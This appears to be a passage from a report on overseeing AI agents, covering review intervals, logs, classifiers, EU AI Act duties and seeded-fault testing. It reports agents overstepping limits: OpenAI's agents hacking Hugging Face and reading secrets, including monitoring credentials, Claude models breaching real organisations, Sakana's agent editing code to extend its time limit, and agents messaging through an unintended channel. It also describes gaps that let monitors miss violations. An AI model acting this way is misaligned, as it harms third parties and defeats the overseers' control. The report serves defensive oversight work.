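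Real reviewers would face far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers and would probably be less suspicious. They would also depend on software to work out the combined effect. In a separate test, the system Hossain and colleagues built for this detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer might read a reassuring statement about the ones it missed.

Clearer displays don't always make people more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The display would have seemed successful if judged only by speed or by the reviewers' own opinions.

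The largest of these experiments concerns facts instead of actions. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate. An AI checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, and the majority verdict of several people was correct for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, people were correct 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those 280 and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

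Jain and colleagues then showed people different parts of the checker's work on these difficult sentences. When people saw its verdict and reasoning, they did better where it was right and worse where it was wrong, with no significant overall gain. When they saw only its search results and the passages it selected, they improved from 71.3% to 79.3% where the checker was right and did no worse where it was wrong. With this kind of help, combined accuracy reached 91.3%.

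In a later round, people from the same pool had become better at the task, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than when they worked alone. Anyone who introduces such an aid should therefore expect to retest it as reviewers gain experience.

For agents, these results suggest sending people the actions on which the classifier has low confidence, with the evidence but without the verdict. Auto mode instead calls on the user after repeated refusals, which may include cases where the classifier has high confidence. Under the suggested approach, however, people would never see the actions that the classifier misjudges with high confidence. Someone reviewing an action may also have to guess what a colleague meant by "clean up", whereas fact-checkers can look up the answer.

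### Whether agents erode the oversight they need

When a classifier handles nearly everything, the person gets less practice, which worries some researchers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent wears down the abilities that supervision requires.

The argument starts with the user, who has to get a job done while judging actions that arrive faster than anyone can read them. After enough routine approvals, the user stops reading. Over time the user also does less of the underlying work and gets worse at recognising when the agent has done it badly. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the operator loses skill while the automation works and needs that skill most when it fails.

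Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which will make the next reviewer less attentive. They infer this from related findings, such as people's preference for AI models that flatter them.

The August study and the habits of Claude Code users fit the claim that people stop reading prompts. The claim that they lose skill rests more on self-reports and on studies of other work, including brain recordings of people who wrote essays with an AI model's help. Some evidence goes against this second claim. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, people working without help improved from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first round and the last. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people checking an agent's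 work for hidden defects, also found better oversight in its second round. But in both cases people were practising the judgement itself, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Their concern is about users who no longer get such practice.

The case for automated review also starts from fatigue. If people catch 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, requiring them to approve every action creates a record of approvals but gives very little protection. A classifier doesn't tire, and using one lets people save their attention for decisions where they might do better. Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this argument. Their remedies include automated checks of properties that need no judgement, and limits on what an agent may do without approval. They also propose breaks, regular work without AI, and planted errors to show whether reviewers are still paying attention.

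The disagreement is over who should decide what the user has authorised. This takes judgement, and errors in it account for most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined. In auto mode the classifier still decides, and the user is consulted only after a run of refusals. By then the user may have been doing something else for an hour and has to work out what the agent was attempting. Mitchell and colleagues would expect people to do this badly, and none of Anthropic's published tests measures how well they do it.

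On the present evidence, an organisation should run a classifier on every consequential action and not count a person who clicks through prompts as a second check. It can reserve human review for decisions people seem to take more seriously, such as approving a plan, and for a short list of irreversible actions. For those, the reviewer should see the likely effect and the evidence, and give a verdict before seeing the classifier's.

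*From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends settling the scope of a task before the agent starts, which might also reduce the misses over consent. If the user has said whether "old branches" includes those on the shared server, the classifier has less to infer. The question has to be specific, though. Yan had a third group write general rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved two thirds of the overstepping actions when prompted.

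## Setting review intervals and logs for AI agents

A classifier that checks an agent's actions before they run will miss some harmful ones, and somebody has to find them later. Suppose an agent spends a night reorganising a company's customer files and starts deleting payroll records. A check before each action could block the first deletion. A monitor that follows the run could stop the agent after a few deletions. A reviewer who reads the log the next morning has the fullest evidence, but can only restore the records from a backup and warn the people affected.

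| Time of review | Longest wait before review | Evidence available | What the reviewer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | None | The proposed action and what came before it | Block it |
| During the run | The interval between checks, plus the time a check takes | Everything so far, including results | Stop the run and limit the harm |
| After the run | The rest of the run, plus the time the review takes | The complete record | Repair the damage and prevent a repeat |

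An organisation can use all three. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has an optional mode for the first. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), a second model examines any step that needs extra permissions, then blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI has also described an after-the-fact review for the programming agents its own staff use.

### OpenAI's half-hour review

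Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, summarises OpenAI's March 2026 account of its monitoring. When an agent's session ends, the language model GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole record, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and their results. Within 30 minutes it assigns a category and a severity, and it sends suspicious sessions to people. Staff don't see the other sessions, which protects the privacy of colleagues who use the agents.

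In five months the system monitored tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 set off moderate-severity alerts, many because OpenAI's staff were provoking bad behaviour to test the agents. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious conduct such as scheming.

The monitor raised 1,000 alerts in five months, or about seven a day for its human reviewers. A small team can read seven sessions carefully, without the approval fatigue that comes from clicking through hundreds of prompts. At this volume, OpenAI could probably also lower the threshold and review more borderline cases.

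The monitor's miss rate is much less clear. The monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, and others that they hadn't. But employees mostly report what they notice, and both they and the monitor could miss a subtle violation. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet measure the miss rate on real work with confidence.

The monitor also did not cover less than 0.1% of the traffic from these agents, mostly in unusual or local set-ups. If the total was 30 million sessions, 0.1% would still be 30,000. Unusual set-ups may also be riskier than standard ones, so the percentage alone is a poor measure of the danger.

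### Why longer runs wait longer for review

OpenAI's half hour starts when the session ends. If an agent works for eight hours and does something forbidden at the end of the first, the monitor receives the record seven hours later and may take another 30 minutes. The violation therefore waits up to 7.5 hours for its first review. In general:

wait = time left in the run + time the review takes

If a violation is equally likely at any moment and the review always takes the full half hour, the waits are:

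| Length of run | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 35 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |
| 8 hours | 4.5 hours | 8.5 hours |
| 3 days | 36.5 hours | 72.5 hours |

A company that gives its agents longer tasks therefore weakens its review, even if it changes no settings. Its reports still show the same half-hour target, and the monitor may meet it every time.

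The remedy is to check at fixed intervals during the run. If a monitor checks every 15 minutes and each check takes 5, a violation goes unreviewed for at most 20 minutes, however long the run lasts. Checking this often takes more work. An eight-hour run has 32 checks, and a monitor that rereads everything from the start each time reads the equivalent of 16.5 complete records instead of one.

Reading only the new part takes less work but can split a violation across two reviews. Suppose an agent copies salary data into a temporary folder in minute 14 and sends that folder to an outside address in minute 16. Neither 15-minute stretch looks alarming by itself. A log that restarts every clock hour has the same weakness. Overlapping the stretches helps when the two steps are close together, but not when they are three hours apart. It is better to keep a running list of relevant facts, such as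 which sensitive files the agent has opened and where it has put copies, and to compare each new action with that list.

Some events should also trigger an immediate check, such as an agent using a permission for the first time or contacting a new server. This is similar to checking a temperature more often as it nears its limit.

### How long detection took in 2026

Incidents in the summer of 2026 make it possible to measure real delays. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic then searched the records of its own hacking tests and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into three real organisations.

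| What happened | Began | Noticed | Made public | Who or what noticed | What the records made possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents took control of an internal service | 26 June | Alert on 27 June; takeover recognised on 5 July | By 26 August | A monitoring tool, then an outage | Staff traced the first alert to the test but let the test continue |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | By Hugging Face in the week of 13 July; by OpenAI on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face's own monitoring | Hugging Face rebuilt the attack from more than 17,000 logged events |
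| Claude models broke into three organisations | April, for the earliest | 23–24 July | 30 July | A search that Anthropic began after OpenAI's disclosure | Stored records revealed all three cases within two days |

Routine reviews of the agents' records did not find the violation in any of these cases. The table can't include incidents that nobody has found, so typical delays may be longer. A third developer, Meta, has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

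OpenAI took nine days to recognise that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's announcement, it contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an alert flagged agents acting against OpenAI's internal systems. While investigating, OpenAI found some Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised at this point that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

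The break-in at Hugging Face does not seem to have set off any alert at OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) gave a more flattering picture in its first public statement about the attack, writing that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The company's later technical report makes clear that the activity behind the alert on 19 July was not part of the break-in.

### When an alert is not enough

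OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, about a day after agents had taken control of an internal service, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff investigated and correctly linked the activity to a hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Staff discovered the takeover only after the service failed on 4 July. They took the service offline, fixed what they had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

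The detection delay for that first alert was short, but staff took another eight days to recognize what it meant. They had an innocent explanation, because a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity. The Robinson crew's simulator training had similarly led the crew to expect a cooldown. OpenAI also says that the incident managers did not know at the time how significant the communication between agents was. In hindsight, it accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

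That part of the history comes from OpenAI's own account. The company asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited their review to events between 7 and 13 July, so it did not cover the decision of 27 June or the response of 19 July.

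Even on 19 July, much of the harm came after the alert. The monitoring tool raised it at 12:03, but staff didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

Until July, OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning focused on programming agents rather than research tests, so the figure of less than 0.1% outside coverage never applied to the work in which the incident happened. The company has since extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every model that can use tools. It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor flags something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

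The last rule matters most because it would stop work unless somebody could show that the work was harmless. On 27 June, work continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. If the rule had applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and both half hours had run in full, work would have paused by 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets. However, staff will sometimes interrupt harmless work, and the wider coverage will produce more alerts than the seven or so a day reported in March.

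OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company developed that system knowing what the incident looked like. And an earlier page would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test.

There is still a gap in the timing. The half hour in the March account starts at the end of a session, and the half hour in the August rules starts when the monitor surfaces a problem. Neither limits the time between the violation and the monitor's first look at it. An organisation that wants a firm limit should count from the action itself. It might require that someone able to stop a run decides on any severe violation within 45 minutes of the act, and divide the time like this:

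- up to 15 minutes until the next check;
- 5 minutes for the check;
- 5 minutes to reach the person on call;
- 20 minutes to decide, with a pause if there is no decision.

Even 45 minutes is a long time for an agent. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 17,600 actions in that attack over four and a half days, or almost three a minute. At that rate, agents would take about 120 more actions in 45 minutes before a decision. Irreversible actions therefore need a check before they run, however good the later reviews are.

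The limit also has to hold at night and at weekends. If reviewers work only from nine to five on weekdays, an alert sent at five on a Friday goes unread for 64 hours. The attackers moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day.

### Records that nobody read

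Anthropic's delay was the longest, at 12 to 16 weeks for the April incidents. It had the evidence all along, but nobody had looked for this problem until OpenAI's disclosure prompted them to. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, found suspicious records the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next. By the time it reported, it had contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

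Reading a small random sample of the records would probably have missed the incidents. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs, and only six were involved. A reviewer who picked 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have had to read about 55,000.

Violations this rare need a specific check that software can run on every record, such as whether the agent connected to a machine outside the test. Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, as would confirming before the tests that the agent could not reach the internet.

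In one of the incidents, even a review a few hours after the run would have been too late. A Claude model published a harmful software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it before the registry's automated security software removed it about an hour later. The model's developer took weeks to detect the incident.

### Auditing, monitoring and steering

People don't read agents' records partly because the records are so hard to read. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh of the research institute Data & Society, describes a case in which researchers asked a system of five cooperating agents a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that takes half an hour to read at an ordinary speed. The information a reviewer needs may also be scattered across plans, tool calls and the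 agents' stored memory.

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. Its answer was within the permitted tolerance, so it would have passed a check of the result. The researchers had to go through its working to discover that it had used a single fly to represent the group, and that this fly happened to be close to the average.

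An acceptable result is weak evidence that an agent stayed within its limits. For example, an agent told to use only public data may produce a correct report from a confidential file.

Monitoring during a run is harder because the reviewer has to understand the record while it is still growing. Passi and Singh recommend "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency", which means showing the few signs that reveal a failure in time to act on it. For example, one of the laboratory's researchers used a plot of a walking fly's left and right front legs. The legs should move alternately, so if the two lines rise and fall together, an earlier step in the analysis has gone wrong. Similarly, the supervisor of a file-handling agent could watch a short list of the folders the agent has changed, shown next to the folders it is allowed to change.

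Such a sign is quick to read but can miss small errors. In the same task, a mistake in numbering the video frames could shift every label by one frame, and the plot would still look plausible. The evidence also comes from one laboratory whose staff mostly study agents' work after it is done, so it helps explain why live monitoring is difficult but is weaker evidence that a particular display makes it work.

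The user steers the agent before the run by restricting its folders, tools or spending, explaining the task and perhaps revising the plan with it. This leaves less to review and can shorten the time before a violation is seen. If every run has to stop after an hour until a monitor has read the record, and a half-hour review follows, the monitor will see any violation within 90 minutes. But something outside the agent has to enforce the limit. Passi and Singh recall that when the company Sakana AI tested its automated researcher, experiments exceeded their time limit and the system tried to extend the limit by editing the code.

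### What an agent's log has to hold

A log can show a violation only if a reviewer can compare each entry with a rule. "Tidied the project folder" is useless for this, because it leaves out what the agent deleted and whether it was allowed to. At a minimum, the log needs the following:

| Entry | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The exact command or tool call, and its result | Deleted 14 files; all deletions succeeded |
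| Time | Start and end, from a clock that the agent can't change | 02:14:07 to 02:14:09 UTC |
| Permission | What the agent was allowed to do, what it was technically able to do, and whose account it used | Allowed: project folder. Able: whole server |
| Target | The exact file, machine, account or recipient | Payroll folder on the finance server |
| Monitor's verdict | Which monitor looked, when, what it concluded, and what a person then decided | Flagged 02:20; run paused 02:31 by the engineer on call |
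| Links | The user's request, the run, the parent agent and any agent that supplied or received information | Started by agent 3 for request 118 |

The distinction between what the agent was allowed to do and what it was able to do comes from Anthropic's incidents. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that ran the test environment knew. A log of the instructions alone would have repeated the error. If the log records both what the agent is allowed to do and what it is able to do, software can flag a mismatch before the agent acts.

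Recording the target also protects reviewers from relying on an agent's mistaken reasoning about what it is acting on. The reasoning is still worth keeping, because it can reveal intentions that the actions alone don't. In all four runs that affected one of the organisations, the Claude model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real. But another Claude model considered whether it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. A reviewer who read only that explanation might have accepted it, although the machine's address would have shown that it was wrong. Accounts that an agent writes after the event are even weaker evidence. Passi and Singh note that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

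The verdict column should never be blank. If no monitor examined an action, the entry should read "not reviewed" and count as a missed check, like the "N/A" entries at San Onofre. Each entry should also include the human decision and the reason for it. An entry for 27 June such as "linked to hacking test, allowed to continue" would have given the next person on call something to question when the service failed a week later.

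Logs should link the actions of different agents because a violation may be spread across several of them. Suppose one agent is allowed to read customer records and another is allowed to post to the company's public website. If the first passes a customer list to the second, which posts it, they have published private data, but their separate logs show only permitted actions. To reveal the violation, a log must connect the file that the first agent wrote with the file that the second opened. OpenAI's agents passed information between separate test runs in this way, through a channel that nobody had intended for communication. A log that links only a parent agent to the helpers it starts would miss that, so it should also record which agents read or change the same files.

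The log should go to a separate system where agents can add entries but can't change or delete them, because an agent with the right credentials might be able to alter a monitor or its records. Axios reports that the secrets OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

Someone also has to be able to analyse the log quickly. Hugging Face used AI models to reconstruct the attack in hours, and estimates that this would usually have taken days. The commercial models it tried first blocked the requests, because the log was full of real attack commands and their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to switch to an openly available model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log within the company. An organisation can test in advance whether its chosen model will process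 this kind of material by giving it an old incident log.

Finally, the log has to last longer than the detection delay. If Anthropic had deleted its records after 60 days, it could not have found the April incidents in July.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets logging and oversight duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. This class includes software that screens job applicants, but usually not an agent that edits a company's code. The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

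| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation | None |
| 14(4) | Provider, through the design; deployer, as appropriate | Overseers can understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system | None |
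| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs that it controls | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to competent people with authority and support, monitor the system according to its instructions, and keep the logs it controls | Logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |

None of these articles sets a review frequency. Article 26 requires a deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must report it immediately. But these duties begin only once the deployer knows of or suspects a problem. A company that kept every log for six months and read none of them would satisfy the storage rule and might never find anything it had to report. It would probably still breach the duty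 to monitor, but an authority would have no fixed interval to enforce.

The provider's instructions could fill this gap. Deployers have to follow them when monitoring a system, so a provider could use them to require that someone review the log every hour.

The duties follow the same postponed timetable as the Act's two-person rule, so for recruitment software they start on 2 December 2027. The Act exempts most research and testing done before a system reaches the market, so it probably would not have applied to the tests in which the July break-ins happened.

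For work of that kind, an organisation has to set the interval through its own rules and contracts. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations using agents secure a right to the records they would need after an incident. Anthropic's case suggests that when an outside firm runs the environment, the contract should also specify who reads the log while the agent is working, how often, and which party can stop the run.

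## Testing whether the arrangement catches violations

A supervisor, a log and a second monitor can all seem well designed and still let violations through. Incident records can't show how many violations get through, because they contain only the ones that somebody noticed. A more direct test uses seeded faults, which are violations that a tester inserts on purpose to see who or what catches each one.

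### Running a trial with seeded faults

The watch should run as usual during the trial, with the same staffing, breaks and other tasks, because people detect more faults when watching is their only job. The tester could proceed like this:

1. List the kinds of violation that matter, such as a slow drift over a limit, a short spike or a forbidden action, and prepare several versions of each from past incidents.
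2. Choose the times at random, covering nights, weekends and busy periods.
3. Insert each fault where it can't do harm. In a plant, this might be a false reading that reaches the display and the monitor but not the automatic controls. With an AI agent, it might be a dangerous command that the software will never run, as in Anthropic's August 2026 study.
4. Give someone outside the crew the true readings, the list of faults and the authority to stop the trial. This person tells the crew that a fault was a test as soon as somebody reports it, before anyone touches the controls.
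5. Record when the fault began, when the monitor raised an alarm, when a person recognised the violation, and whether the alarm came first.

The tester should leave the fault in the monitor's input even after a person reports it, to see whether the monitor would have caught it too. Suppose 120 seeded faults give these invented results, and the monitor does go on to detect the 18 faults in the first row:

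| What happened | Faults | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| A person noticed before any alarm | 18 | 3 minutes |
| The monitor raised an alarm and a person responded in time | 84 | 5 minutes |
| The monitor raised an alarm and nobody responded in time | 6 | – |
| The monitor was silent and a person noticed in time | 3 | 22 minutes |
| The monitor was silent and nobody noticed in time | 9 | – |

The monitor missed 12 of the 120 faults (10%), and people missed 9 of those 12, so 7.5% of all faults went undetected. Nobody acted on the alarms for another 6 faults, so the arrangement failed for 15 faults in total (12.5%). The delays need to appear beside that figure because they cover only the faults that someone caught.

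The table doesn't give the person's own miss rate. People noticed 21 faults without an alarm, but for 90 others the alarm sounded before they had a full chance to notice. To measure what they would catch if the monitor failed, the tester can mute the alarm for some extra seeded faults while leaving it on for real violations. If people miss 42 of 60 muted faults, their miss rate without the alarm is 70%. The faults that the monitor misses may be harder for people too, so the tester should also keep the figure of 9 out of 12 for those faults, although it rests on very few cases.

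### Why a test full of faults is too easy

Running all the faults in one afternoon to save time would probably give a falsely low miss rate, because people miss more targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect).

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed that people doing a laboratory version of baggage screening missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, the miss rate rose to 16% when 10% of the images contained a target and to 30% when 1% did.

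Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested the effect on experts at work in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, and their method is a good model for a seeded trial. Over nine months, they inserted 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. Each case had a fictitious name and a plausible history. The radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, but none reported recognising an inserted case. They missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session and missed an average of 12% of the same cancers.

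The two settings differed in the number of cancers, and in the laboratory the radiologists also knew that no patient was waiting for the result. They missed a smaller share of the cancers there, even though knowing this might have made them less careful. For someone testing a monitoring arrangement, the size of the difference matters more than its cause. The laboratory session would have understated the clinic's miss rate by more than half.

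Some of these misses may be slips of the hand. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let ten people press a key to reverse their previous answer, while ten others had no such option. The table compares the miss rates:

| Experiment | Targets in half of images | Targets in 10% | Targets in 1–2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 7% | 16% | 30% |
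| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Evans and colleagues | 12% | – | 30% |

When participants could correct their answers, the remaining rise from 4% to 10% was not statistically significant, but ten people are too few to rule out a real effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites later work in which corrections did not remove the effect in harder searches. It is still easy to let people take back an answer. For example, a short delay before an approved command runs would let a user cancel a hasty approval.

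Mind wandering may explain more of the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) interrupted 60 people after a quarter of their searches to ask whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. This result relies on people reporting their own thoughts accurately, but it fits the older finding that breaks reduce the vigilance decrement.

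Feedback can also affect whether the low-prevalence effect appears. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments, including one on spotting road hazards, in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Repeatedly hearing that "nothing there" was correct may teach people to expect nothing. But Fleck and Mitroff, as well as Dewis and colleagues, found the effect without giving feedback, so withholding feedback does not reliably prevent it.

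People are more likely to miss rare kinds of target, even when targets in general are fairly common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. A good average detection rate can therefore hide a kind of violation that people almost never catch, so the tester should report the rate for each kind separately.

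These percentages may not apply to a control room. A mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, while a reading can cross its limit and return before anyone looks. Operators are probably also more likely to miss a violation when violations are rare, since vigilance experiments find the same pattern with other signals.

### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports routinely test baggage screeners with seeded faults. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system reveals that the threat was fictional. The airport records the share of these images that each screener detects, called the hit rate. In the EU, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

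One objection is that people learn to spot the fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic. Some showed a weapon passing through another object or lying at an odd angle, and others showed it where no attacker would put it, such as on top of a small purse. The problem was mostly with images of loose items in trays, 65% of which looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of images of bags and suitcases.

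The average hit rate at that airport was 88%. If screeners caught every one of the unrealistic images, their hit rate on the realistic ones would be:

(88 − 34)/(100 − 34) = 82%

That would raise the miss rate from 12% to 18%. The assumption is extreme, because screeners surely missed some of the unrealistic images, but it shows how much poor fakes could lower the measured miss rate. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the hit rate is still useful for comparing screeners, since those with higher hit rates also do better in a certification test. An organisation that wants the absolute miss rate needs more realistic fakes. It can build them from real incidents and have staff from another site try to pick them out before the trial.

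### When seeding changes the watch

Even fake violations that monitors can't tell from real ones can make monitoring look better than it normally is, because they make violations more common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. Mixing in 50 more displays that contained the letter raised its frequency to 25%, and people then found more of the original targets. If an organisation plants many fakes for a month and then stops, the detection rate it measured will no longer apply.

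One way to keep test cases from changing the performance they are meant to measure is to insert them slowly. Evans and colleagues did this with mammograms, raising the share with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, which they considered too little to affect performance. Another is to insert test cases permanently, as airports do, so that monitoring is measured under its normal conditions. A single burst of test cases is less useful. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that screeners detected banned objects better in a batch full of them and that the improvement carried over to the next batch, which had few, as Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. But Chen and Howe cite evidence that such gains fade within a few dozen searches.

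Permanent seeding also improves detection only for the kinds of fault it includes. When Becker and colleagues asked people to look for either of two letters and seeded only one, detection of the other did not improve. In a later experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter seeded more often, which may explain the result. A plant that seeds only high-temperature faults may therefore train its operators to overlook low-pressure faults.

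Seeded faults can also distract from real ones. In two laboratory experiments, Chen and Howe compared pairs of readers with single readers who also saw many fake targets. The fakes raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The single readers probably found more of the real targets, but they seem to have raised more false alarms. In the first experiment, they took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image was clear, compared with 13.5 for the pairs. Chen and Howe found no convincing gain in people's ability to tell targets from harmless images and did not recommend a clinical trial.

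That was a very high rate of fakes. One seeded fault per 12-hour shift, taking five minutes to handle, would use 0.7% of the crew's time. The more serious risk is that people will mistake a real violation for a test. If real violations occur once a month and seeded ones once a day, about 97% of violations are fake. OpenAI's staff let real misbehaviour continue in June 2026 partly because they traced the alert to a hacking test. Crews should therefore treat every violation as real until the person who holds the list of seeded faults tells them otherwise, and that person should stop seeding whenever the process is in trouble.

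### How many faults to seed

A short run without a miss proves little. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Sixty trials without a miss are consistent with a miss rate as high as 5%. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes about 300 trials without a miss. A single miss in 60 trials raises the upper bound from 5% to about 8%. At one fault per eight-hour shift, with three shifts a day, 60 trials take 20 days and 300 take 100 days.

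The bound applies only to the mixture of faults in the trial. If the 60 faults consist of ten of each of six kinds, catching all ten of one kind is still consistent with a miss rate as high as 26% for that kind.

When there are misses, the range is often wider than people expect. For Anthropic's classifier, which missed 17% of 52 cases, it was about 9% to 30%. To estimate a miss rate near p to within a margin m on either side, the tester needs roughly:

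n = 4p(1 − p)/m²

Estimating a miss rate of 17% to within 5 percentage points takes about 226 faults. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a change in the arrangement cut the miss rate from 30% to 15%, the tester needs about 120 faults before the change and 120 after it.

Software can check thousands of recorded faults overnight, so the monitor's detection rate is quick to estimate. But this test leaves out breakdowns and delays in the live system, and estimating the person's miss rate still requires slow trials. Managers should be especially careful about judging individuals on a month's results. A screener who detects 88% of fakes in the long run and sees 20 a month will fall below an 80% minimum by chance in about one month in twelve.

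### Checking that the monitor still works

Seeded faults are too infrequent to reveal a monitor's breakdown quickly, so the monitor needs to send a regular signal to a separate device that sounds an alarm when the signal stops. If the signal is due every 5 minutes and the alarm sounds after two missed signals, a breakdown goes unnoticed for at most 10 minutes.

A monitor that breaks down once every 30 days and stays down for 36 hours before anyone notices is out of action 5% of the time, as in the earlier example where the person and the monitor together missed about 10% of violations. With the signal, the monitor is down unnoticed only about 0.02% of the time, and the joint miss rate returns to about 7%, provided that someone watches closely during repairs.

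Sending a test reading through the whole path, from the monitor's input to the alarm in the control room, is a better check than a message that the computer is running. In 2003, FirstEnergy's servers were back up while its alarms still weren't working. The test reading should carry a label that keeps people from reacting to it. It should be just over the limit, because a wildly high reading would set off the alarm even if somebody had entered the wrong limit. A second reading just under the limit should produce no alarm. A standard dangerous command and a standard harmless one can test an AI classifier in the same way. If it blocks both or allows both, it needs attention.

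### Drills with the monitor off

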